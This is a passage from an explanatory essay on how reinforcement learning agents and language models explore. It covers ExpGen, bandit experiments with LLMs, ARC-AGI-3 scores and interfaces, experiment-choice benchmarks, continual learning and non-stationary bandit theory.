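Zisselman and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. When they replaced the exploration policy with random actions, the score on new mazes fell from 8.2 to 6.2, not far above PPO's 5.6. Giving PPO a memory didn't help (it scored 5.4). Using four reward-seeking policies instead of ten made little difference (8.0). So most of the gain came from exploring systematically when the policies disagreed.

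This works only if the exploration policy itself performs well on unfamiliar levels, which it did. In Maze, its score was 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with a 38.8% drop for a policy trained on the game's reward. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can memorise the route to a reward, but that exploration is harder to memorise because the behaviour is more varied.

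Exploration learned in training does not always work in new situations. In one experiment, an agent with memory was trained on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. It solved 85% of them but did no better than a random policy on new mazes. It had apparently learned to explore only to identify which training maze it was in, which did not help in new ones.

Exploration also failed to help in some games. Zisselman and colleagues chose the required level of agreement separately for each game, and in five of the 16 they required agreement from only one of the ten policies. A policy always agrees with itself, so this setting effectively turns exploration off. In BigFish, where levels differ in features such as the colour of the fish, ExpGen scored 6.0, while a method that trains the agent to ignore irrelevant features scored 18.5. When an agent fails because it responds to irrelevant features,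 better perception helps it more than exploration does.

### Evidence since 2023

An agent can also learn this behaviour by imitation, without any reward for exploring. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to play Maze while seeing only the area around the mouse. These players had to search, and took 52 steps on average, compared with 29 for players who could see the whole maze. The researchers then trained a network to copy the players with the restricted view, but showed it the whole maze. It scored 6.4 on new mazes, while a network that copied the sighted players scored 3.4. More than doubling the number of demonstrations from the sighted players raised the second network's score only to 3.7.

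The same method worked on a real robot arm that fits pegs into holes. The demonstrators couldn't see the shape of the hole and had to feel their way. After training on two shapes, the robot succeeded with two unfamiliar ones in 100% and 96% of attempts, compared with 20% and 17% when it had copied people who could see the hole.

Results are more mixed in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and can't try anything before deployment. Designers usually penalise actions that the data doesn't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows the disadvantage with a choice between two arms. One gives a reward half the time in the data, and the other never appears. A heavily penalised agent always chooses the familiar arm, while an agent that plans over its uncertainty tries the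 other arm briefly and then picks the better one. If five pulls out of a hundred are enough to judge the new arm, the second agent earns on average 1 reward fewer than the first when the new arm's success rate is 30%, and 20 more when it is 70%.

Across 33 standard datasets, the algorithm was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 with low-quality or reasonably broad data, but on only three of the 15 with medium-quality, narrow data. Narrow data makes it hard for the agent to learn a model of the world good enough to plan with, even though it also leaves a lot of uncertainty that exploration might help resolve. The importance of memory varied greatly by task. When the agent could no longer use its history, its average score fell from 43.2 to 1.3 in four mazes but rose slightly in one set of walking and running tasks.

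Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument in *Beyond Markovian* to language models that reason through mathematics problems. A model can get the highest possible reward in training by memorising answers, so ordinary training doesn't necessarily teach it to reconsider a failed approach. They proved that a policy which rules out candidate answers one at a time can do exponentially better than one that can't adapt. With eight equally likely candidates, for example, the fixed policy succeeds one time in eight, while the adaptive policy always succeeds.

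That proof assumes the policy finds out whether each candidate is right, but a model working alone on a test gets no such feedback. The training method raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points over GRPO, depending on the model. Reconsidering more often didn't by itself make a model more accurate. Before this training, one model reconsidered more often than it did afterward but solved fewer problems.

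### How much exploration one episode justifies

With enough zoos, the robot would learn to read maps reliably and would not need the windows. Similarly, Zisselman and colleagues' theory of imitation includes an error term proportional to √(I/m), where m is the number of training tasks and I measures how much the demonstrator knew about the particular task. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve this term, as would hiding three quarters of that information from the demonstrator. More varied training can therefore replace some exploration at test time.

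The ability to respond to failure is still useful after better training. If training raises the chance of a correct first guess from 0.8 to 0.98, and the probabilities of the other labels shrink in proportion, the average loss is 0.2 from repeating that guess and 0.035 from elimination. Both losses are a tenth of what they were, so elimination is still far better. Elimination also adds no loss when the first guess is right, because the agent never has to use it.

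Other kinds of exploration have drawbacks. Looking through every window takes longer than following a map, and some wrong actions do harm that the agent can't undo. Ghosh and colleagues also measure performance in a single episode, which leaves the agent little time to use what it learns. They point out that this favours policies that exploit more than Thompson sampling does. The untried method from the earlier example, which needed 14 uses to justify a trial, wouldn't be worth trying in an episode of ten steps.

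An uncertain agent can also plan instead of exploring. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), a small language model helps to plan when a trained policy is unsure of its next action. To measure how unsure the policy is, the system runs the policy's network several times with random parts switched off and compares the answers. Planning may be enough when the agent already has the information it needs, but it can't provide information the agent has to act to get, such as what is behind a closed door.

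### A drive that is usually off

ExpGen's exploration policy has an exploration drive in the full sense, since it explores for its own sake. On its own, it would visit the whole maze but avoid the cheese, which is the game's goal. It is useful because it acts only when the other policies disagree. Zisselman and colleagues also tried training a single policy on a mixture of the game's reward and the reward for exploring, so that the drive was always present. The best mixture did better than PPO on new mazes, but every mixture did worse than ExpGen.

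A robot in *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) does something similar without switching between policies. It scores each possible movement partly by the information it expects to gain. This part of the score averaged 13.3 in uncertain cases and 0.09 in the others, so it had little influence when there was not much to find out. In one test, the robot turned to see what was beyond a row of chairs, while a version that considered only its goal largely stayed in place.

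These experiments support the view that a capable agent needs to explore when it is uncertain. They don't show that it needs a constant drive to explore, and the agents that learned by imitation or elimination had no reward for exploring. But a designer who removes noise and bonuses still has to make sure the agent can tell when it is unsure. Ten policies trained on the same 200 mazes may all choose the same wrong turn, in which case ExpGen won't explore because they agree. Those policies have no memory, so they may well choose that turn again when the agent returns to the same spot. An agent that remembers its failures can recover even if it was confident at first, as the elimination rule does after a wrong guess.

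## How well language models with frozen weights explore

A language model in everyday use has frozen weights and no exploration bonus, and only the sampling temperature pushes it to try different options. Language models are therefore the main test of whether a trained system explores well enough without a mechanism added for that purpose. The results changed so much between 2024 and late 2026 that the date of each experiment matters.

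### Models that settled too soon

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described simple bandit problems to language models in words and let the models choose. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, report that only one of the 32 prompt designs in that work led to reliable exploration. That design used GPT-4, the best model of its day, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and gave the model a summary of its past results instead of the raw list.

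*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 on bandits with ten arms and 50 pulls. The smallest version, with two billion weights, tried 40% of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first ten pulls. Because they had no information about the untried arms, even the larger models would miss the best arm about 35% of the time. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they tried only a quarter of the arms.

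Schmied and colleagues asked the largest version of Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, to write out the UCB rule, calculate each arm's score and then choose an arm. Its calculation identified the right arm 87% of the time. When its calculation was right, it still chose the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time and followed the calculation only 21% of the time. The case for doing without an exploration drive assumes that an agent that can work out what is worth trying will then try it, but Gemma 2 seldom did.

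The model chose well once it had the information. When the researchers made the largest version try every arm once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. Reinforcement learning also helped the smallest version, which tried 12% more of the arms after 30,000 updates, although the share it tried fell before it rose. Adding an exploration bonus during this training, worth one point for each new arm the model tried, helped more and raised the share from 50% to 70%.

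Raising the temperature is a cruder way to make a model explore. Gurjar and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B 20 times on a bandit with 500 pulls. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, it never picked the best arm during the second half of 18 of the 20 runs, and its average regret was 90. At 1.5, this never happened and regret fell to 34.6, but the model still picked the best arm only two thirds of the time and gave more invalid answers. The UCB algorithm's regret was 17.6.

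Temperature acts on single tokens, but the number of tokens that change is a poor guide to how much the action changes. "Open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but are different actions, while two long sentences with few words in common can describe the same action. Gurjar and colleagues therefore had the model list several whole actions and drew one at random, reducing the randomness on a schedule. This lowered regret to 28.7 without changing the weights, so even a model of this size still needed a form of annealing after training.

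### Better on average, and more often stuck

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on many five-armed bandits of 50 pulls each. Some versions learned from reward and others from imitating UCB. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the models on new bandits with 300 pulls. The trained models had about the same average regret as UCB and Thompson sampling.

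Chen and colleagues also counted suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure at step t if the agent never picks the best arm from step t onward. The table shows the results for the version with seven billion weights, with failure rates converted to numbers of runs.

| Agent | Share of 300 pulls on the best arm | Runs out of 64 with no pull of the best arm from step 150 on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 before training | 63.1% | 0 |
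| Trained on the bandit's own rewards | 79.8% | 3 |
| Trained on rewards based on regret | 81.1% | 4 |
| Trained on worked examples of UCB | 81.3% | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB's choice | 85.7% | 6 |
| UCB | 80.6% | 3 |
| Thompson sampling | 78.5% | 0 |
| Greedy | 71.7% | 16 |

Among the trained models, the version with the best average also abandoned the best arm most often. An average can hide such failures. Suppose one agent picks the best arm 86% of the time in every run, while another picks it 95% of the time in nine runs out of ten and 5% of the time in the tenth. Both average 86%, but anyone who relies on the second agent for a single long run has a one in ten chance of getting a run in which it rarely picks the best arm. Chen and colleagues found that most runs were near the average before training, but afterwards the runs fell into two groups, in which the model picked the best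 arm either nearly always or hardly ever.

The counts are small, and the difference between six failures and UCB's three could easily be chance. The difference from the untrained model is less likely to be. The four trained versions together failed in 17 of 256 runs, and a model with that failure rate would have only about a 1% chance of completing 64 runs without a failure. But the untrained model's lack of failures doesn't indicate skill, because it picked the arm with the highest average so far only 65% of the time, and an agent that chooses this erratically will keep returning to every arm.

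The model's written reasoning helps explain the failures. In this experiment, UCB's bonus for an arm pulled N times out of t total pulls was 0.5 × √(ln t / N). The version with six failures had learned 0.5 × √(ln(N + 1) / N) instead, so an arm's bonus no longer grows while the model pulls other arms. Suppose arm A averages 0.8 and arm B returned −0.2 on its only pull. Under the real rule, B's score overtakes A's after about 125 pulls, and B is pulled again. Under the learned rule, B's score stays at about 0.22, so the model never pulls B again. Training had rewarded the model for matching UCB's choices, and a greedier rule usually matched them because UCB nearly always picks the arm with the highest average late in a game.

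Entropy collapse, which makes a model's outputs less varied during training, may have the same effect. However, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

### Collecting evidence and using it

An agent can fail at a bandit task because it collects the wrong evidence or draws the wrong conclusion. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that separates these two causes. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased one. Only the final answer counts, so the player presses buttons only to gather information.

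Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. A red result raises that to 37.5%, and a green one lowers it to about 6%. The best strategy is to press whichever available button currently looks most likely to be the biased one. An ideal information-seeker therefore looks greedy in this game, so the variety of an agent's choices can be a poor measure of its exploration.

The best possible player names the right button 67.8% of the time. The 50 human volunteers and the best language models both scored about 61%. To separate errors in collecting evidence from errors in drawing conclusions, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have been right with the evidence each player had collected. Letting models reason at length recovered 10.9 percentage points lost to bad conclusions but only 3.0 points lost to bad evidence. Several models drew conclusions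 at least as well as people did, but every model collected worse evidence, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one.

GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. With extended reasoning, the buttons it was pressing by the end of a 15-round game had, on average, a 61% chance of being the biased one. This suggests that reasoning improves exploration, though less than it improves the use of evidence. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, and the later models did far better on a harder test.

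### Games without instructions

The test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists exploration as one of four abilities the games measure. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

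Random moves don't beat any level after the first. The designers checked this by running programs that made as many as a million random moves in each game. Trying everything in turn doesn't score well either, because the score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

In March 2026 the best models scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. On July 9 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model had scored 30.2% and finished five public games that no model had beaten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes ARC Prize's explanation that stronger logical reasoning "enables more autonomous exploration". If that is right, the models explored better because they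 reasoned better about what to test.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard interface and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between steps. With its reasoning kept and at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline comes from tests on about 500 members of the public and counts only those who finished the level.

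Before the launch, the foundation had expected that models might solve the games but would need many more exploratory moves than people. It found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as people do. This is also relevant to whether such a model has an exploration drive, because a player who enjoyed pressing unfamiliar buttons would keep making extra moves after working out the rules. Astra made few extra moves, even though models aren't told how the games are scored. Counting moves on the last level of each game would be a stricter test, because exploring there can't help on later levels.

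In a separate test, the foundation let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to plan routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. This comparison tested Astra's model of the game, so it was directed exploration with a clear use.

Later models have confirmed the result. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all in November 2026. These scores may come from either interface, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, so small differences between them mean little.

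### One set of weights, two interfaces

The interface matters because it determines what the model retains from one action to the next. The standard interface keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. Astra's weights were the same with both interfaces.

| Reasoning effort | Standard interface | Reasoning kept |
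|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If the model works out that clicking a blue cell turns a wall but doesn't put this in its notes, it has to infer the rule again from its record of moves or repeat the experiment. The move it used to explore is then wasted. Rentschler and Roberts found the same dependence on memory in their much smaller agents.

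OpenAI had described the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official interface discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

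The gap may exist because the model needs its earlier conclusions and the standard interface discards them. It may also exist because the standard interface is unfamiliar, since OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept. Both explanations may be true. The first fits the finding that effort hardly matters once the reasoning is kept, since the model no longer has to work out each game afresh at every move. It may also explain the odd result in the first two rows, because a model that does no private reasoning has none for the interface to discard.

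People also disagreed about which score is fair. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use but ruled out interfaces built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different interfaces. On the standard interface, the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months. The interface that matters for predicting how a deployed model will explore is the one it will run in.

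### Names that mislead

The games contain no words or numbers, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. Each game also has a fixed goal and an end. Few real tasks are like this, and two studies from the second half of 2026 cover some of what the games leave out.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) varies the names of the arms in three-armed bandits. The arms always pay 75, 50 and 25, so pulling each one once reveals all the payoffs. In one version the names are random strings. In another they are "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which either match the payoffs or have "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives regret for a task in which the model recommends clothes, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

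| Agent | Random names | Accurate names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 (doesn't see names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With swapped names, OLMo chose the worst option every time in all ten runs. This would make sense if the model treated it as certain that "Highest" gives the largest reward, since a reward of 25 would then imply that the other two options give even less. Only trying another option could contradict the name. A learner that starts with a probability of zero for a new method gets stuck in the same way.

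The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues made all the payoffs negative but kept the gaps between them the same. The models seem to treat only positive numbers as good results, so they would settle for a first reward of 25 but try something else after −25.

Warning the models that the arms' names might be misleading and telling them to explore made them try more arms. This usually reduced regret when the names were wrong and increased it when they were right. The names mostly didn't affect Gemini's choices, which suggests that stronger models are less easily misled. But when understanding the names required knowledge about clothing, Gemini's regret rose from 0.07 with helpful names to 0.56 with misleading ones. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026, and each condition had only ten runs, though the largest effects are too big to be due to chance.

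### Choosing experiments

Every research experiment uses time or equipment, and its result may be partly luck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model under test has 40 hours on one graphics processor. It describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next.

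Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions as the models and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. They measure skill by the computing time needed to reach a given score. If the best human attempt takes 40 hours of computing time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 2.3, though the uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months, so the leading models have recently improved mostly by reaching good results with less experimenting.

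Older models behaved much like Gemma 2 did on its bandit tasks. OpenAI's o1 typically found one workable solution and then only adjusted its settings. After the first 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Models have also become better at predicting the results of experiments. Good predictions let a model skip experiments whose outcome it can foresee, which have little value of information, and spend its time on uncertain ones.

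Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a weakness that would not show up in a deterministic game. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied when nothing changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. If a researcher runs 20 equally good recipes once each and keeps the winner, the winner will on average look nearly 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. A model that learns quickly when one trial is conclusive can still trust a single noisy result too much.

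The clear score also seemed to help. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, so the models had to judge their own progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, these drops aren't statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this version.

The models' winning ideas were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the result reflects what can be done in 40 hours more than a lack of curiosity in the models.

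### What training supplied

These results show that a model with frozen weights and no active exploration bonus can explore very well if it keeps what it learns. They don't show how the model acquired that ability. The developers of the leading models haven't published their training methods in enough detail to rule out exploration bonuses, rewards for varied output or practice on thousands of similar games.

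Models may plausibly have had such practice. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, used that test's scheme for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the scheme. Developers can also study the public ARC-AGI-3 games and build more like them. The official score comes from games that developers haven't seen, so a model can't just memorise the answers. It could still have learned how to explore such games by playing many others, as agents do in meta-reinforcement learning.

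A model can do well on puzzles that need no exploration and still do poorly in games that require it. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November 2026, scores 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC tests, which show worked examples and ask for the rule, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 5.8% in October. None of these models, nor GPT-6.2, has an exploration bonus when deployed. A less suitable interface may explain part of the difference, but much of it probably comes from size and training.

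## Learners whose weights never stop changing

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same throughout, so a frozen model that has worked them out can keep using them. Outside such games, restaurants get new owners, programmers adopt new tools and motors wear out. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed think that no amount of training can prepare an agent for every such change, so its weights should keep changing as long as it runs. If they are right, exploration may have to continue too, because a system that keeps learning needs something new to learn from.

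### A world too large to learn once

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is obvious, because the world contains many other agents. An agent can store only a rough approximation of such a world. It does best when the approximation suits the part of the world it is in, and it has to revise the approximation when it moves on.

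On this view, continuing to learn can be worthwhile even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose an agent can store only one number, which it uses to predict the temperature. It spends 1,000 steps in a cellar at 10 degrees, then 1,000 in a greenhouse at 20, and keeps alternating between them. The best fixed prediction is 15, which gives a squared error of 25 at every step. An agent that shifts its prediction halfway towards each new reading makes large errors just after it enters the other room, but its average squared error is about 0.13.

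An agent with room for two numbers could learn both temperatures and then stop. The main disagreement is over whether real agents can ever be in that position. One argument that they can starts from the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds roughly that large models trained on enough varied data converge on the same description of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* suggests that, if this is true, an agent trained on enough simulated worlds should work in the real one without further learning. Sutton replies that any simulator is tiny compared with the real world. It will leave out the wear in a particular robot's motors, or what another person is thinking. Javed adds that engineers have to notice and fix a simulator's mistakes, whereas an agent that had learned its own model of the world could correct it from experience.

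In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to make the idea precise. They treat the agent as a computation running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can compute inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell turns on or off depending on its eight neighbours. Because the environment contains the agent, it always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. They argue that in this setting any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

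The result depends heavily on the agent's objective, which Lewandowski and colleagues call interactivity. It rewards behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. They measure it by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a version that stops learning. An agent that stops learning therefore scores zero, almost by definition. The objective also resembles a curiosity reward, so these agents have an exploration drive from the start. The argument doesn't show that a dining program rewarded only for good meals must keep learning. The objective is also hard to satisfy. In their tests, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep learning, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

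Limited memory is a more practical reason to keep learning. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) point out that a small agent in a big world can't store everything, so it has to take in, keep and discard the right information. Javed's example of successful revision is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

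### Can notes replace new weights?

Language models can already revise a good deal without changing their weights, by writing notes and rereading them. *Teaching AI to learn*, by the news outlet Transformer, compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. People disagree about how much models can achieve with such notes.

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a network with frozen weights can't replace long-term learning by imitating a learner. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch by updating its weights a million times. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, watches and learns to predict the program's moves. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play on. The original program would keep improving if its training continued,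 and might find strategies that nobody had shown it. Byrnes expects the frozen imitator wouldn't keep improving, even if its context held every move so far, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates, each building on the last, using only temporary activity in a fixed network.

Byrnes also proposes an experiment: remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. Its network has a fixed number of layers, and within those layers it has to make sense of the textbooks again each time it produces a token. But the ideas depend on one another. For example, nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. A human student is also confused at first, but after some weeks her brain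 has changed and she can read the same sentences easily.

One commenter replied that a model isn't limited to what it can work out in a single pass through its layers. It can write an explanation of matrices, read it back and build on it, and reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that help it. Byrnes answered that these notes would just be more textbook material, and the textbooks already contain good explanations. He says nobody has run the experiment.

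The ARC-AGI-3 results support the commenter's view for short-term learning. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games very well once it could keep its reasoning. But a game's rules are much simpler than a new branch of mathematics, and Byrnes accepts that context can imitate a small number of weight updates. He compares what people can learn in one minute with what they could discover in 100 years.

How much this matters depends on how much new understanding a job requires. Byrnes himself says that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do many eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. The commenter thinks even automating AI research might need little learning after training, because the field's concepts are already well developed.

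### Learning that needs no exploration

Even if an agent's weights must keep changing, it needs to explore only when its actions determine what it can observe. A weather model can update itself every day forever without exploring, because tomorrow's weather will arrive whatever the model predicts. The agent that moves between the cellar and the greenhouse doesn't explore either, nor does Byrnes's student, who learns by reading.

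A greedy agent can detect when the option it favours gets worse, but not when one it has abandoned gets better. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5, and the agent judges each arm by its last few hundred results. If A's probability drops to 0.3, the agent will soon detect the change and switch to B. If B's rises to 0.9 instead, the agent will miss it because it only chooses A. It will keep earning an average of 0.6 per choice when it could earn 0.9.

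Sutton's own proposal for continual learning includes a kind of trial and error that does not address this problem. He says that ordinary training gradually uses up the variety provided by its random starting weights. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights to the network so that useful ones can be found during training. This variety is inside the network, so an agent could use continual backprop and still choose the greedy action every time.

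### Bandits whose arms change

In a fixed world, the best policies have regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, showed how badly such a policy can do when payoffs change abruptly. Let R be a policy's regret over T choices if nothing changes. They proved that, under mild conditions, there is a version of the same bandit in which a worse arm becomes the best one for a while and the policy's regret is at least

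C × T / R,

where C depends on the payoffs but not on T. The lower the regret in the fixed world, the higher it can be in the changing one.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an agent makes a million choices and loses 0.1 each time it tests the worse arm. At some point that arm becomes 0.1 better than the favourite, and a single test reveals this. If the agent spaces its tests evenly, it loses the following amounts.

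| Tests of the worse arm | Lost on tests | Most it can lose before noticing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.4 | 7,143 | 7,144 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

Garivier and Moulines proved that no policy can guarantee regret of a lower order than √T over T steps when reward distributions can change. A policy with logarithmic regret in a fixed world can then suffer regret of order T/log T. For a million steps, the natural logarithm of T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

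They also tested two policies that forget. One, sliding-window UCB, calculates each arm's average and exploration bonus from recent choices only. If the agent hasn't pulled an arm within the window, it has no data on that arm and has to try it again. The other policy gradually reduces the weight of older results. Both had regret close to the lower limit when the designers knew roughly how often to expect changes.

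One of their simulations shows that forgetting and exploring solve different problems. Three arms gave rewards with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third arm's probability was 0.9 between choices 3,000 and 5,000. Standard UCB detected the rise quickly, because it had tried the third arm too few times to rule it out. After the probability fell back to 0.4, UCB took a very long time to switch to another arm. With 2,000 results averaging 0.9, the arm's overall average would need about 8,000 more pulls to fall to 0.5, and the simulation had only 5,000 choices left. More exploration would not have helped much, because UCB was already getting the arm's new, poorer results and needed to discard the old ones.

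Payoffs can also drift gradually. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let them change at every step but limited the total change to an amount V. With K arms, the best regret that any policy can guarantee then grows in proportion to

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Ignoring constants, this is about 12,600 for two arms, a V of 1 and a million choices, compared with 1,000 for √T and 14 for the logarithm. Besbes and colleagues attribute the difference to the conflict between remembering and forgetting. Old results make an average more precise but may no longer be true, and an agent that discards them has to explore more to replace them.

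Their policy, Rexp3, discards everything it has learned at regular intervals and starts again. In the same example, its formulas give a restart about once every 11,000 choices and a random pick slightly less than one time in a hundred. The rate of random picks doesn't fall over time. In simulations with two arms whose payoffs rose and fell in opposite waves, the policy kept up with the changes but never stopped trying the worse arm.

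A simpler policy in *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) limits how much the agent can lose by exploring. The agent chooses between a steady arm and a changing one. It starts each period by pulling the changing arm, and if the losses from that arm reach a set limit, it switches to the steady arm until the next period.

Faster change doesn't always make exploration more valuable. Besbes and colleagues show that when the total change grows in proportion to the number of choices made, regret does too, whatever the policy. In the extreme case, an arm's payoff is different at every step, so testing the arm reveals nothing about its next payoff.

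All these policies explore according to a built-in rule, but an agent that expects change could behave similarly by calculating the value of information. Suppose the dining program's favourite restaurant deserves a 7, and the place across the road deserved a 4 on the last visit. The second place has a 2% chance each month of getting a new owner, after which it is equally likely to deserve a 9 or a 4. The program will have 60 more dinners in town after any visit. One month after the last visit, going back would lose about 2.95 points that evening and gain only about 1.2 later, so the program should stay away. After three months, it would lose about 2.85 and gain about 3.5, so it should go back.

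The program will keep checking restaurants it has rejected, even without added noise or an exploration bonus, because its uncertainty about them grows between visits. But it needs a roughly correct estimate of how often restaurants change, or a fixed rate of exploration in case that estimate is wrong.

### When steady inputs hide errors

Adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting their model of a machine as they run it, have a related problem. Suppose a room's temperature is a × u + b, where u is the heater setting and the true values are a = 2 and b = 10. The controller keeps the heater at 5, so the room stays at 20 degrees. Every reading fits the true values, but it also fits a = 4 and b = 0, because both pairs give 5a + b = 20.

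A controller that discounts old readings, so that it can follow changes in the room, gradually loses the information that distinguished these possibilities. Small measurement errors can then push its estimates far from the true values while its predictions stay accurate. The error becomes visible only when someone asks for 30 degrees. If the controller's estimates are a = 4 and b = 0, it will set the heater to 7.5, and the room will reach only 25.

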